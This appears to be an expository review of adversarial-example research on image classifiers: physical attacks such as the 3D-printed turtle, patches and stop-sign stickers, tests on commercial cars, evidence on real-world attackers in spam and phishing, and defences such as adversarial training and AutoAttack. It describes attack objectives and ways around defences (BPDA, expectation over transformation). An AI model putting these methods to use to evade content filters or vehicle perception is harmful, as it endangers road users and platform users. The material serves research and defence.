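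"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle with colours designed to make Inception-v3 label it "rifle", a target chosen at random. The colours were designed to work under any rotation of the turtle, brightness from half to double, camera noise and printing errors. In 100 photographs taken from different positions around the turtle, the network labelled it "rifle" 82% of the time, gave another wrong label 16% of the time and classified it correctly 2% of the time. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59% of photographs and was classified correctly in 10%. The network correctly classified unaltered prints of both objects.

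Only two objects were printed, but 200 simulated ones were classified as the target label in 83.4% of views on average. These results show that an attack can still work when the viewpoint changes. They assume a white-box attacker, and covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible perturbation. The method is not guaranteed to work under conditions outside the chosen range.

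### Patches and stickers

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used the same idea to make a sticker that works in scenes the attacker has never seen. They gave up any attempt to hide the change and replaced a small region of the picture completely. If A(p, x, l, t) is the picture x with patch p added at location l after transformation t, the attacker solves

maximise E_{x, t, l}[log P(c | A(p, x, l, t))].

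The average now runs over pictures and locations as well as transformations, so the patch can't depend on a particular background.

In one demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think the patch works because an ImageNet classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to label the most conspicuous one.

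The researchers also pasted patches digitally onto 400 test pictures at each of several sizes. A patch computed on four networks also worked on a fifth, and all the patches did much better than a picture of a real toaster. In a third-party phone app, the printed patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers hadn't adjusted the patch's colours for printing, which may have weakened it.

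Eykholt and colleagues attacked a stop sign with black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. If δ is the perturbation and M is a mask that confines it to the stickers' area, their objective is

minimise λ‖M·δ‖_p + NPS + E_i[J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), c)].

J is the loss for the target label c. The pictures x_i include real photographs of signs taken in different conditions as well as synthetic variations, and T_i rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in each picture. NPS is Sharif and colleagues' penalty for unprintable colours. For each colour in the design, it multiplies the distances to all printable colours, so an exactly printable colour adds nothing.

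To find the best positions for the stickers, the researchers first computed a perturbation that could cover the whole sign, using an l_1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute changes) to favour a few strong changes. They then placed the mask where those changes were concentrated and recomputed the perturbation within it.

The stickers made a classifier read the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from an approaching car. On a second classifier, they succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of video frames. The researchers had built both classifiers and knew their parameters. Neither classifier was part of a car, and their accuracies on ordinary images were 91% and 95.7%.

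These classifiers also received pictures already cropped to the sign. A driving system first has to find signs in a whole street scene, usually with an object detector, a model that marks regions of the picture and labels each one. Other researchers soon objected, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), that the attacks did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues report that they extended their method to YOLO, a widely used detector.

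### A production car in 2019

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, say theirs was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. They worked at Harman International's automotive security unit. They had no access to the car's model, so they developed the attack on two surrogate classifiers trained on German speed signs. At every step, they averaged the attack over new random transformations.

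The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer, so they screened about 1,500 designs before printing any. They showed each design on a television, photographed it from many positions and tested a third classifier on the photographs. About 100 designs fooled this classifier in over 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. The researchers chose a final set from these by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert.

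About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these did so on almost every lap. All the printed designs had already passed a demanding selection, so it would be misleading to apply this rate to adversarial signs in general. But a real attacker could screen designs the same way, so the experiment is a good test of what a patient attacker could achieve.

The 40% also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which is closer to an attack on availability than to a misreading. The researchers counted the attack as a failure when the car ignored a sign altogether, although a driver relying on the display would have missed the speed limit.

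### Four vehicle models and thirty combinations

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to make a system miss a sign. They borrowed or rented four vehicle models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they tested.

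Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. RP2 was a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method adapted for detectors, while SIB and FTE came from other groups. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published white-box success rates, and the rebuilt SIB exceeded its published rate by 24 points.

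The researchers computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed it as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The researchers tested each of these five pairings of car and sign with six combinations of attack and surrogate. They drove each of the 30 resulting tests three times on an empty rooftop car park, at 5 mph in afternoon sunshine. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

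| Car and sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Does the car remember a sign hidden for 60 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE failed on all four cars, although it had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

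### How a car's memory changes the odds

The published rates and the 6.67% measure different things. The original papers mostly tested single video frames and averaged the results. A car has many chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and Wang and colleagues found that three of the four models store a sign in memory after detecting it once. They parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present and updated their displays only when they passed its position. By comparison, ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

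With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. If stickers hide a real sign with 90% probability each time, they hide it throughout with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. If a poster passes for a sign with 10% probability each time, the car accepts it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. However, neighbouring views of the same stickers are unlikely to be independent, and if all 20 attempts succeeded or failed together, the probabilities would stay at 90% and 10%.

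To apply this reasoning to measured success rates, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n stretches of road, with success rates f_1 to f_n. If d is the distance over which the model normally detects the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign, their estimates are

hiding: (f_1 × … × f_n)^(d/(n·v·t))

appearing: 1 − [(1 − f_1) × … × (1 − f_n)]^(d/(n·v·t)).

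The car has d/(v·t) chances to detect a sign, where d is the detection distance, v is the car's speed and t is the time it takes to memorise the sign. The number of chances therefore falls as speed rises. If a car can detect a sign from 45 metres and memorises it in one second, it has about 20 chances at 5 mph but only three or four at 30 mph. In this example, the faster speed would raise the hiding attack's success rate from 12% to about 70%. The rooftop speed limit, which the researchers observed for safety, may therefore have made hiding harder than it would be on a road.

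They applied the formula to white-box attacks on research models, using printed stop signs outdoors and assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Success at its weakest distance | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5 to 10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5 to 10 m | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15 to 20 m | 5.2% |

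RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but its estimated success rate is low because the model usually recognised the sign at closer range. When the researchers transferred the attacks to six other models, the average success rate was 39.1% per frame and 12.6% with memory. Much of the apparent gap between laboratory and product results could therefore come from how researchers count success.

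Memory can also change which attack works better. Per frame, SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. With memory included, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. This predicts that it's easier to make a system detect a false sign than miss a real one, but the researchers didn't test appearing attacks on the four cars.

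The evidence that memory protected the cars is weaker than the formula suggests. C1 had no lasting memory of stop signs, yet all six attacks on it failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that had one. The scoring may partly explain C1's result, because even a brief display of the stop sign could count as recognition. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and they can't inspect the cars' software to check other explanations, such as better detectors or different training images.

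### What four vehicle models can show

The two successful combinations show that an attacker without access to a car's software can reliably disable a recognition function in a recent product, but they don't show what proportion of cars are vulnerable. The researchers estimate that their findings generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by the five candidate brands, including the brand they didn't test and the untested models from the other four, some of which may use different cameras or software.

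Three runs per combination are also very few, since an attack with a 63% chance of success would still fail all three about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same result, because every combination either always worked or never did. They could not easily do many more, as a session with 14 signs took over two hours per vehicle and the light would have changed. Still, the 84 failed drives make it unlikely that many of these attacks would often work under the same conditions. Night, rain and ordinary road speeds remain untested.

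The researchers in this study also printed only one design for each combination of attack, surrogate and sign, and did not adjust it after watching a car's response. Morgulis and colleagues, by contrast, screened 1,500 designs, and an attacker who owned the target model could keep testing new ones on it. The 6.67% is best read as the success rate of existing attacks applied without adjustment. A determined attacker might do considerably better against one chosen model.

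Both car studies recorded the sign-recognition system's output, not whether a car drove through a junction or broke a speed limit. A driver may see the real sign, and an automated car may have other information that prevents a mistake. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a newer test that came closer to measuring an effect on driving. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of it was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The pattern exploited the way paired cameras estimate depth, so the attack targeted distance measurement, not image classification.

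## Do real attackers use adversarial images?

The claim that real attackers use adversarial images can mean that people try to deceive image classifiers in everyday use, that they do it with images designed to cause the error, or that they compute those images with gradients, as most attacks in the research literature do. There is plenty of evidence of deception, and good evidence that spammers and illicit advertisers design images for the purpose. Researchers who looked for criminals using gradients have not found any.

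Some of the deception is harmless. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, presumably without any expertise in machine learning. The costume was staged, but the cone and the granola bar were ordinary objects that someone happened to try. These examples show that people enjoy deceiving a classifier, but they are little evidence of whether anyone designs images to do it.

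### Spam and illicit advertising

Image spam is the oldest well-documented case with money at stake. At first, spammers used pictures to avoid filters that checked only text, so there was no image classifier to deceive. Once defenders began to analyse the pictures, spammers altered them in response.

*Stealthy Porn*, by Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), is the most detailed study of altered images in crime. They looked for sexual images that advertisers of illicit products had altered to escape automatic filters. They downloaded 4,042,698 images from popular posts on two Chinese platforms that prohibit explicit content, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Their program picked out images that contained text or a QR code, located the people in them, and checked each person separately for explicit content. It then ran four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo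 and Clarifai, and kept only the images that at least one of them missed.

This left 4,353 images, or about one in 930. All four detectors missed 35.6% of them. The program had already discarded every image that all four caught, so this figure is not the detectors' miss rate for explicit pictures in general. In a test of the program on 500 images, half of them genuine examples, 21 of the 233 images it reported were false alarms.

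The main evidence of deliberate design is how the advertisers worked. The largest campaign ran from April to July 2018, used 1,314 accounts and promoted at least seven mobile apps. Of its 1,325 images, 1,238 were versions of one picture, altered in different ways. It is hard to see why anyone would make so many versions, most of them less attractive than the original, except to get past automatic checks. The researchers couldn't see which checks the platforms ran, so they couldn't tell which classifier, if any, the images had deceived.

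Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the criminals had used attack methods from the research literature. They searched the whole collection for images with almost invisible changes that had passed all four detectors, and found none. To test whether their program could detect such images, they made 200 with Carlini and Wagner's attack on Yahoo's open model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, and the program caught 196. They concluded that the criminals probably relied on a fixed set of visible edits, "not gradient descent".

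This is good evidence that almost invisible perturbations were rare or absent on these platforms in 2018. It is weaker evidence that nobody used gradients, because an advertiser has no reason to keep a change invisible. Someone could use gradients to compute a strong, obvious pattern, and a search for almost invisible changes would miss it. The test with 200 images has the same limitation, since Carlini and Wagner's attack is designed to keep perturbations small.

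The case studies in MITRE's knowledge base ATLAS include demonstrations as well as crimes, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much crime there is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews the ATLAS list, along with well-known papers that describe their attacks as practical. Some of the attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to attack it. The masks that people wore during an identity check, which the NIST taxonomy counts as real evasion, are a better example of an attack with a motive, and a mask requires no access to the model.

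### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

In July 2022, researchers and practitioners met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss the security of machine learning. Some participants from industry repeatedly said, "Real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) developed this remark in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, arguing that attackers subvert machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against the attacks researchers study.

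Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal passwords, and this detector used deep learning to measure how closely a page resembled a known brand's. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to sort. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found methods that phishers had known for decades.

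The sample shows how ordinary phishers behave, but it probably misses the most capable attackers. The company sent these pages to experts because they lay close to the boundary between "phishing" and "legitimate". An attacker who had the gradients, or a good surrogate model, could keep altering a page until the detector confidently classified it as legitimate, and the experts would never see it.

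It is also unclear how many of the pages succeeded. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the 9,000 as false negatives, phishing pages that the detector passed as legitimate. If experts caught a page during sorting, it had confused the model but had not got through the company's whole system.

Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Facebook uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision is delayed and draws on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer flagged the spam, or why. The attacks in the earlier sections need either a model's parameters or a quick answer to each query, and a spammer facing this system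 has neither.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If time matters more than queries, the third-place team may have done better, which a query count alone would not show. Researchers seldom measure the time or money an attack takes. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

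The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answer in their presentation, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Two papers on intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins on computer networks and not at images, also discuss the finding. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes it more carefully, as a failure to identify any attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack on intrusion detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it confirms that the claim is still current but doesn't add a new search.

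### Phishing pages since 2022

A larger study of phishing gives similar evidence. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors that compare screenshots or logos with those of known brands. Their dataset contained 451,514 real phishing pages imitating 270 brands, reported between July 2021 and July 2023. Most of the detectors did markedly worse than in their developers' own tests. The researchers manually reviewed 6,000 failures and found that many involved fairly simple, visible changes. The researchers created the study's computed perturbations themselves and added them to logos from popular legitimate websites.

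The failures are weaker evidence of what the phishers intended. Most phishers had probably never encountered these seven detectors, several of which are research systems. One page that caused a failure showed Facebook's name in capitals and in a different font. Its maker may have wanted to confuse a detector, or may just have copied the page carelessly. The collection also contains only pages that somebody had reported, so it leaves out any that neither the software nor the public noticed.

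A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector, which limits how far a phisher can alter it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested this with 470 people. Half judged legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages, phishing pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and real phishing pages from the set of 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues collected. Three of the researchers' four kinds of alteration deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing, but people noticed the fourth, which added typing errors, more often.

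They also spotted the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. This suggests that the evasive changes made the pages less convincing, but the two sets differed in other ways too. The researchers did not have the same pages with and without the changes, and the real evasive pages covered only eight of the 15 brands. Everyone in the study knew they were looking for phishing, so people in ordinary life would probably catch fewer pages of every kind.

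### How much access do outsiders have?

Criminals may avoid the methods in research papers because they lack the access those methods require. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what a third party could see or change in one of their projects. They then compared the answers with the requirements of six kinds of attack, including evasion, poisoning and model theft.

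Outsiders could query the model in 39.5% of cases and could not in 48.1%; the remaining answers were missing or fell in between. The model was public in 7.7% of cases. Combining the answers, Grosse and colleagues found that 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders enough access for a white-box evasion attack, and 34.6% gave them enough for a black-box attack. In another 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but had no access to the outputs, the model or the training data, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer.

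Survey respondents also said how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that eleven published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Does not apply |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
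| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | None |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Does not apply |
| No answer | 19.1% | Does not apply |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six kinds of attack are possible in practice, but that studies often assume attackers can do more than is realistic. For evasion, they note that most published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that few respondents reported. They recommend that researchers aim for fewer than 100.

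The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because a system that allows unlimited queries also allows 500. In total, 24.1% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for ten of the eleven attacks. An attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could work against the systems of at most 44.4% of respondents. On these figures, reducing the number of queries would increase the share of respondents exposed to attack, but would less than double it. Some image attacks already meet the target, as Square Attack often does against undefended networks that return scores.

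The survey is also only a rough guide to image classifiers. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 values, far fewer than a typical colour photograph has, and data on the scale of ImageNet were uncommon. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers put the margin of error at around 6%.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so few incidents partly because few systems are vulnerable. This is plausible for white-box attacks, since only 4.1% of the systems in the survey were vulnerable to them, but much less so for black-box evasion, since a third were open to it. Lack of access can explain why attackers don't compute a target's gradients directly, but not why there are so few reports of them using queries or surrogates.

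### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues' explanation is that attackers have easier methods. Researchers often motivate their work with an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Designing the stickers takes effort and expertise, and they may not work on the car's model. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over, cover it with a bag or put a picture of another sign on top. No model can recognize a missing sign, whatever the angle or light. Wind and vandals already remove signs, so a self-driving car has to cope with intersections where the sign is gone, whether or not its classifier resists stickers.

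The NDSS 2025 tests on real cars support the point about reliability, since nearly all of the printed attacks had no effect.

The same reasoning undermines several other popular examples, because in each one a person backs up the classifier and the attacker has to deceive both. Some papers imagine a driver who designs a number plate that a traffic camera misreads. But a person may review the photograph, and a plate that confuses only the software would only guarantee that review, so the driver would prefer something that defeats human reviewers too. A forger who makes a bank's software read a larger sum on a cheque still has to worry about a teller who looks at the picture. Someone who wants to pass as another person at a guarded entrance would rather have a disguise that deceives both the guard and the camera than spectacles that deceive only the camera.

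Evtimov and colleagues likewise found that attackers had methods other than adversarial examples. The argument about attackers' effort and spending also agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues, who expect a real attacker to choose the strategy that achieves the goal with the fewest resources.

### When there is no sign to knock over

The argument is much weaker for attackers who have to get a particular picture past a classifier. Someone who wants to post a prohibited image on a large platform can't remove the filter, and no person reviews every upload. Gilmer and colleagues accept this and describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view sport, spammers, and harassers who post compromising pictures of a victim. They note that illegal streamers already alter their video to escape detection. For these people, deceiving the classifier is the easiest way to reach their audience on that platform.

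Cost still influences which method attackers use. An advertiser who can make a visible edit in a few seconds has little reason to train a surrogate model, as long as enough of the edited pictures get past the classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of crudely edited pictures get past it, that 90% of computed ones would, and that each picture that does earns ten cents. Computing the pictures then earns an average of five cents more per picture. The advertiser would need 100,000 pictures to recover $5,000 spent on expertise and equipment, but only 1,000 to recover $50.

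This assumes that every posting needs a new picture. If advertisers can post the same file repeatedly, they need only one crude edit that works, and at a success rate of 40% it takes two or three attempts to find one. Yuan and colleagues found advertisers doing both. One picture appeared 4,171 times on Baidu Tieba, while the largest campaign included over a thousand versions of another. Platforms that recognise and remove copies push advertisers to make new versions, which makes a method that works nearly every time more useful.

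Attackers can also lose accounts when their attempts fail, as Debenedetti and colleagues argue in their work on flagged queries. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the altered advertisements. On Weibo, 399 of the 472 accounts were still active. The advertisers could evidently cope with losing as many accounts as they did on Tieba, partly by taking over other people's. They don't seem to have responded by switching to more sophisticated images, at least not to any the researchers could recognise.

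### Could there be cases that nobody has noticed?

Incidents may occur but go unrecorded. When an adversarial image gets past a filter, the filter logs it as permitted, and the operator may never look at it again. The AI Incident Database can list only what someone noticed and reported. A company that finds such an image has little reason to publish it, because that would reveal the weakness to other attackers.

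Even when investigators find an image, they may not be able to tell how somebody made it. Noise from an ordinary editing program, a pattern from random search and a perturbation computed from a surrogate model's gradients can all look like grain to a person. Investigators with only the picture would often have to guess, and if they saw noise, they would probably suspect an editing program first.

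Poor detection could hide a few skilled attackers, or even many, but it isn't evidence that they exist. It also explains a lack of known attacks better for some systems than for others. An operator might never notice an advertisement that slipped through, but investigators would probably look closely at a series of crashes at one junction and find any stickers that caused them.

Low stakes could also explain the shortage of cases. Deceiving a photo-tagging service or a hot dog app earns an attacker nothing, and many commercial classifiers have similarly low stakes. If that is the main reason, incidents should increase as companies use image classifiers for decisions worth money, such as approving identity documents. The lack of past incidents would then be weak evidence about the risk to a new system with higher stakes.

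Attackers may also not need gradients to do the damage that researchers worry about. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about malicious files. An attacker could try random changes and keep the best one at each step, much as a gradient attack does. Square Attack already works this way for images. The absence of gradients therefore offers defenders little protection if the attacker can make enough queries.

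The cost of an attack is the part of the argument most likely to change. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018, when designing an adversarial stop sign took "a lot of effort and expertise". The Yuan study's images date from the same year, and Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing pages from 2022. Language models can now write some attack code, so attackers probably need less expertise than they did. In the invented example, reducing the fixed cost from $5,000 to $50 brings the method within reach of a campaign the size of the largest one on Tieba. Cheaper computation wouldn't make the stickers a better choice than knocking over the sign, but it could well change what spammers and illicit advertisers do.

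## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows about them?

If adversarial images become easy enough for spammers to compute, operators will need defences that still work after attackers have studied them. Many published defences have failed against such attackers because they made a model's errors harder to find without correcting them.

OpenAI's 2017 post explains the problem with a thought experiment in which a developer hides a model's probabilities and makes it return only the top label. A tiny change to a picture then has no visible effect on the output, so the gradient gives the attacker no information. But the model still labels every picture it used to mistake for a cat as "cat", so the defence has made the errors harder to find without fixing them.

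Some defences work only by denying the attacker a useful gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. Attackers can instead use the gradients of a substitute model or the target model's answers to queries. A model can also learn to mask its gradients by accident, if training makes its output very flat around the training images. OpenAI reports that adversarial examples transferred from another model often fool such a model when a direct attack fails.

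Defensive distillation had this weakness. The developer trains one network on ordinary labels, then trains a second on the first network's probabilities, so a picture's label might be "95% cat, 4% dog, 1% fox" instead of "cat". This was meant to smooth the model's output in the directions an attacker would exploit. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attacks defeated it, as described earlier.

### Seven of nine defences

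Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these defences completely and one partially, staying within the limits each defence's designers had set.

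They found three ways in which a defence can make gradients useless, and a way around each.

Some defences produce **shattered gradients** because they include a step with no usable slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the computed slope is zero. The attacker runs the picture through the real defence but, when computing the gradient, treats the rounding step as if it did nothing. If g is that step and f is the classifier, the attacker uses the gradient of f at the point g(x). Following it might raise a pixel from 0.52 to 0.56, which changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

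Other defences resize or alter the image at random, which makes the gradient from any single run unreliable. An attacker can get around this by averaging gradients over many runs, using the expectation-over-transformation method that produced the 3D-printed turtle.

A defence may clean the picture with a long optimisation loop before classifying it. Computing a gradient through the loop is like computing one through an extremely deep network, and the gradient can vanish (shrink to almost nothing) or explode (become enormous). The attacker avoids the loop by searching only among pictures that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

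Under these attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two others. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some designers had combined with them. The seventh defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST digits. Athalye and colleagues argue that it too has no robustness in principle, and that imperfections in the defence's implementation caused the best attack to fail.

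Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020, although by then many designers of recent defences had tried to break them using attacks that took the defence into account. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They write that breaking a single defence is now so routine that researchers typically don't see it as a contribution.

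### What an adaptive attack must include

An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs with knowledge of the defence, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. The broken defences suggest what it needs:

- The target is the whole system, including any cleaning step, detector or source of randomness.
- The attacker's objective matches what counts as an error for that system.
- The attacker has a substitute for any gradient that is missing, random or misleading.
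- The search continues until further steps stop helping. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.
- The perturbation stays within the limit that the defence claims to withstand.

Nobody can be sure that a search for adversarial examples was thorough, but some results show that it wasn't. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs, most of them hardness inversions, where a stronger attacker appears to do worse. A single-step attack may beat an iterative one, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Random sampling may find errors that a gradient attack misses. Raising the perturbation limit may not raise the success rate, as happened in the targeted attack on Phi-3.5-Vision. An attacker with no perturbation limit may still fail on some images, even though that attacker could replace each image with one of a different class.

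Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not reveal every case of masking. A defence that shows none of them has passed a minimum check, but an untried attack could still break it.

### Adversarial training

Of the nine ICLR papers, two did not rely on masked gradients, and both used adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues' version solves

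minimise over θ: E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem under the standard rule. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, which is to choose the parameters for which the attacker's highest loss is as low as possible on average.

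A linear classifier with two classes shows what this changes, because its inner maximum has an exact solution. Suppose the score for the correct class is s, and the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function. The attacker can lower the score by at most ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|), so the two kinds of training minimise

ordinary: log(1 + e^(−s))

adversarial: log(1 + e^(−s + ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|))).

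In the earlier example with 150,528 values, the score was 0.5 and the attacker could lower it by 1.18, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.47 and an adversarial loss of 1.09. Training can reduce the adversarial loss by raising the score or shrinking the weights, so it discards weights that help the attacker more than they help accuracy.

Deep networks have no such formula, so developers approximate the maximum with PGD. For each batch of images, they run several PGD steps against the current parameters, then update the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With seven PGD steps, each update needs eight gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training.

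Adversarial training needs a good inner search for adversarial examples. If the search takes only one step, the network can learn to defeat that step by distorting its loss surface and remain vulnerable to better searches. This probably explains why OpenAI wrote in February 2017 that adversarial training masks gradients, since developers then mostly used FGSM, a one-step method. Athalye and colleagues found no such masking in Mądry and colleagues' version. Their attacks left it with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), consistent with its designers' claims.

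The protection from adversarial training depends on the type of perturbation used. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on l_infinity perturbations gives limited robustness under other norms.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a great deal of expert time, so researchers also use a standard test called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports separately:

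- Auto-PGD with no target label.
- A targeted Auto-PGD, with an objective based on differences between logits.
- A targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between classes.
- Square Attack, the random search.

An image counts toward the model's accuracy only if the model withstands all four attacks on it. The privacy study's results for one face-recognition network show why. At a limit of 0.031, the network kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each version of Auto-PGD. Its accuracy under the four together was 0%, so each version of Auto-PGD must have failed on a few images where another attack succeeded.

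RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers consider adaptive tests valuable but too slow to standardise. They argue that a fixed test can estimate robustness accurately if the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the three kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues broke. RobustBench makes an exception for methods that come with a proof.

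The leaderboard also shows the result of any stronger attack that its maintainers know of. For eleven models trained fairly conventionally, the designers' own combination of attacks lowered the AutoAttack figure by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points. The difference is much larger for some models with unusual components, as these RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 show.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the best known attack | What lowered it |
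|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
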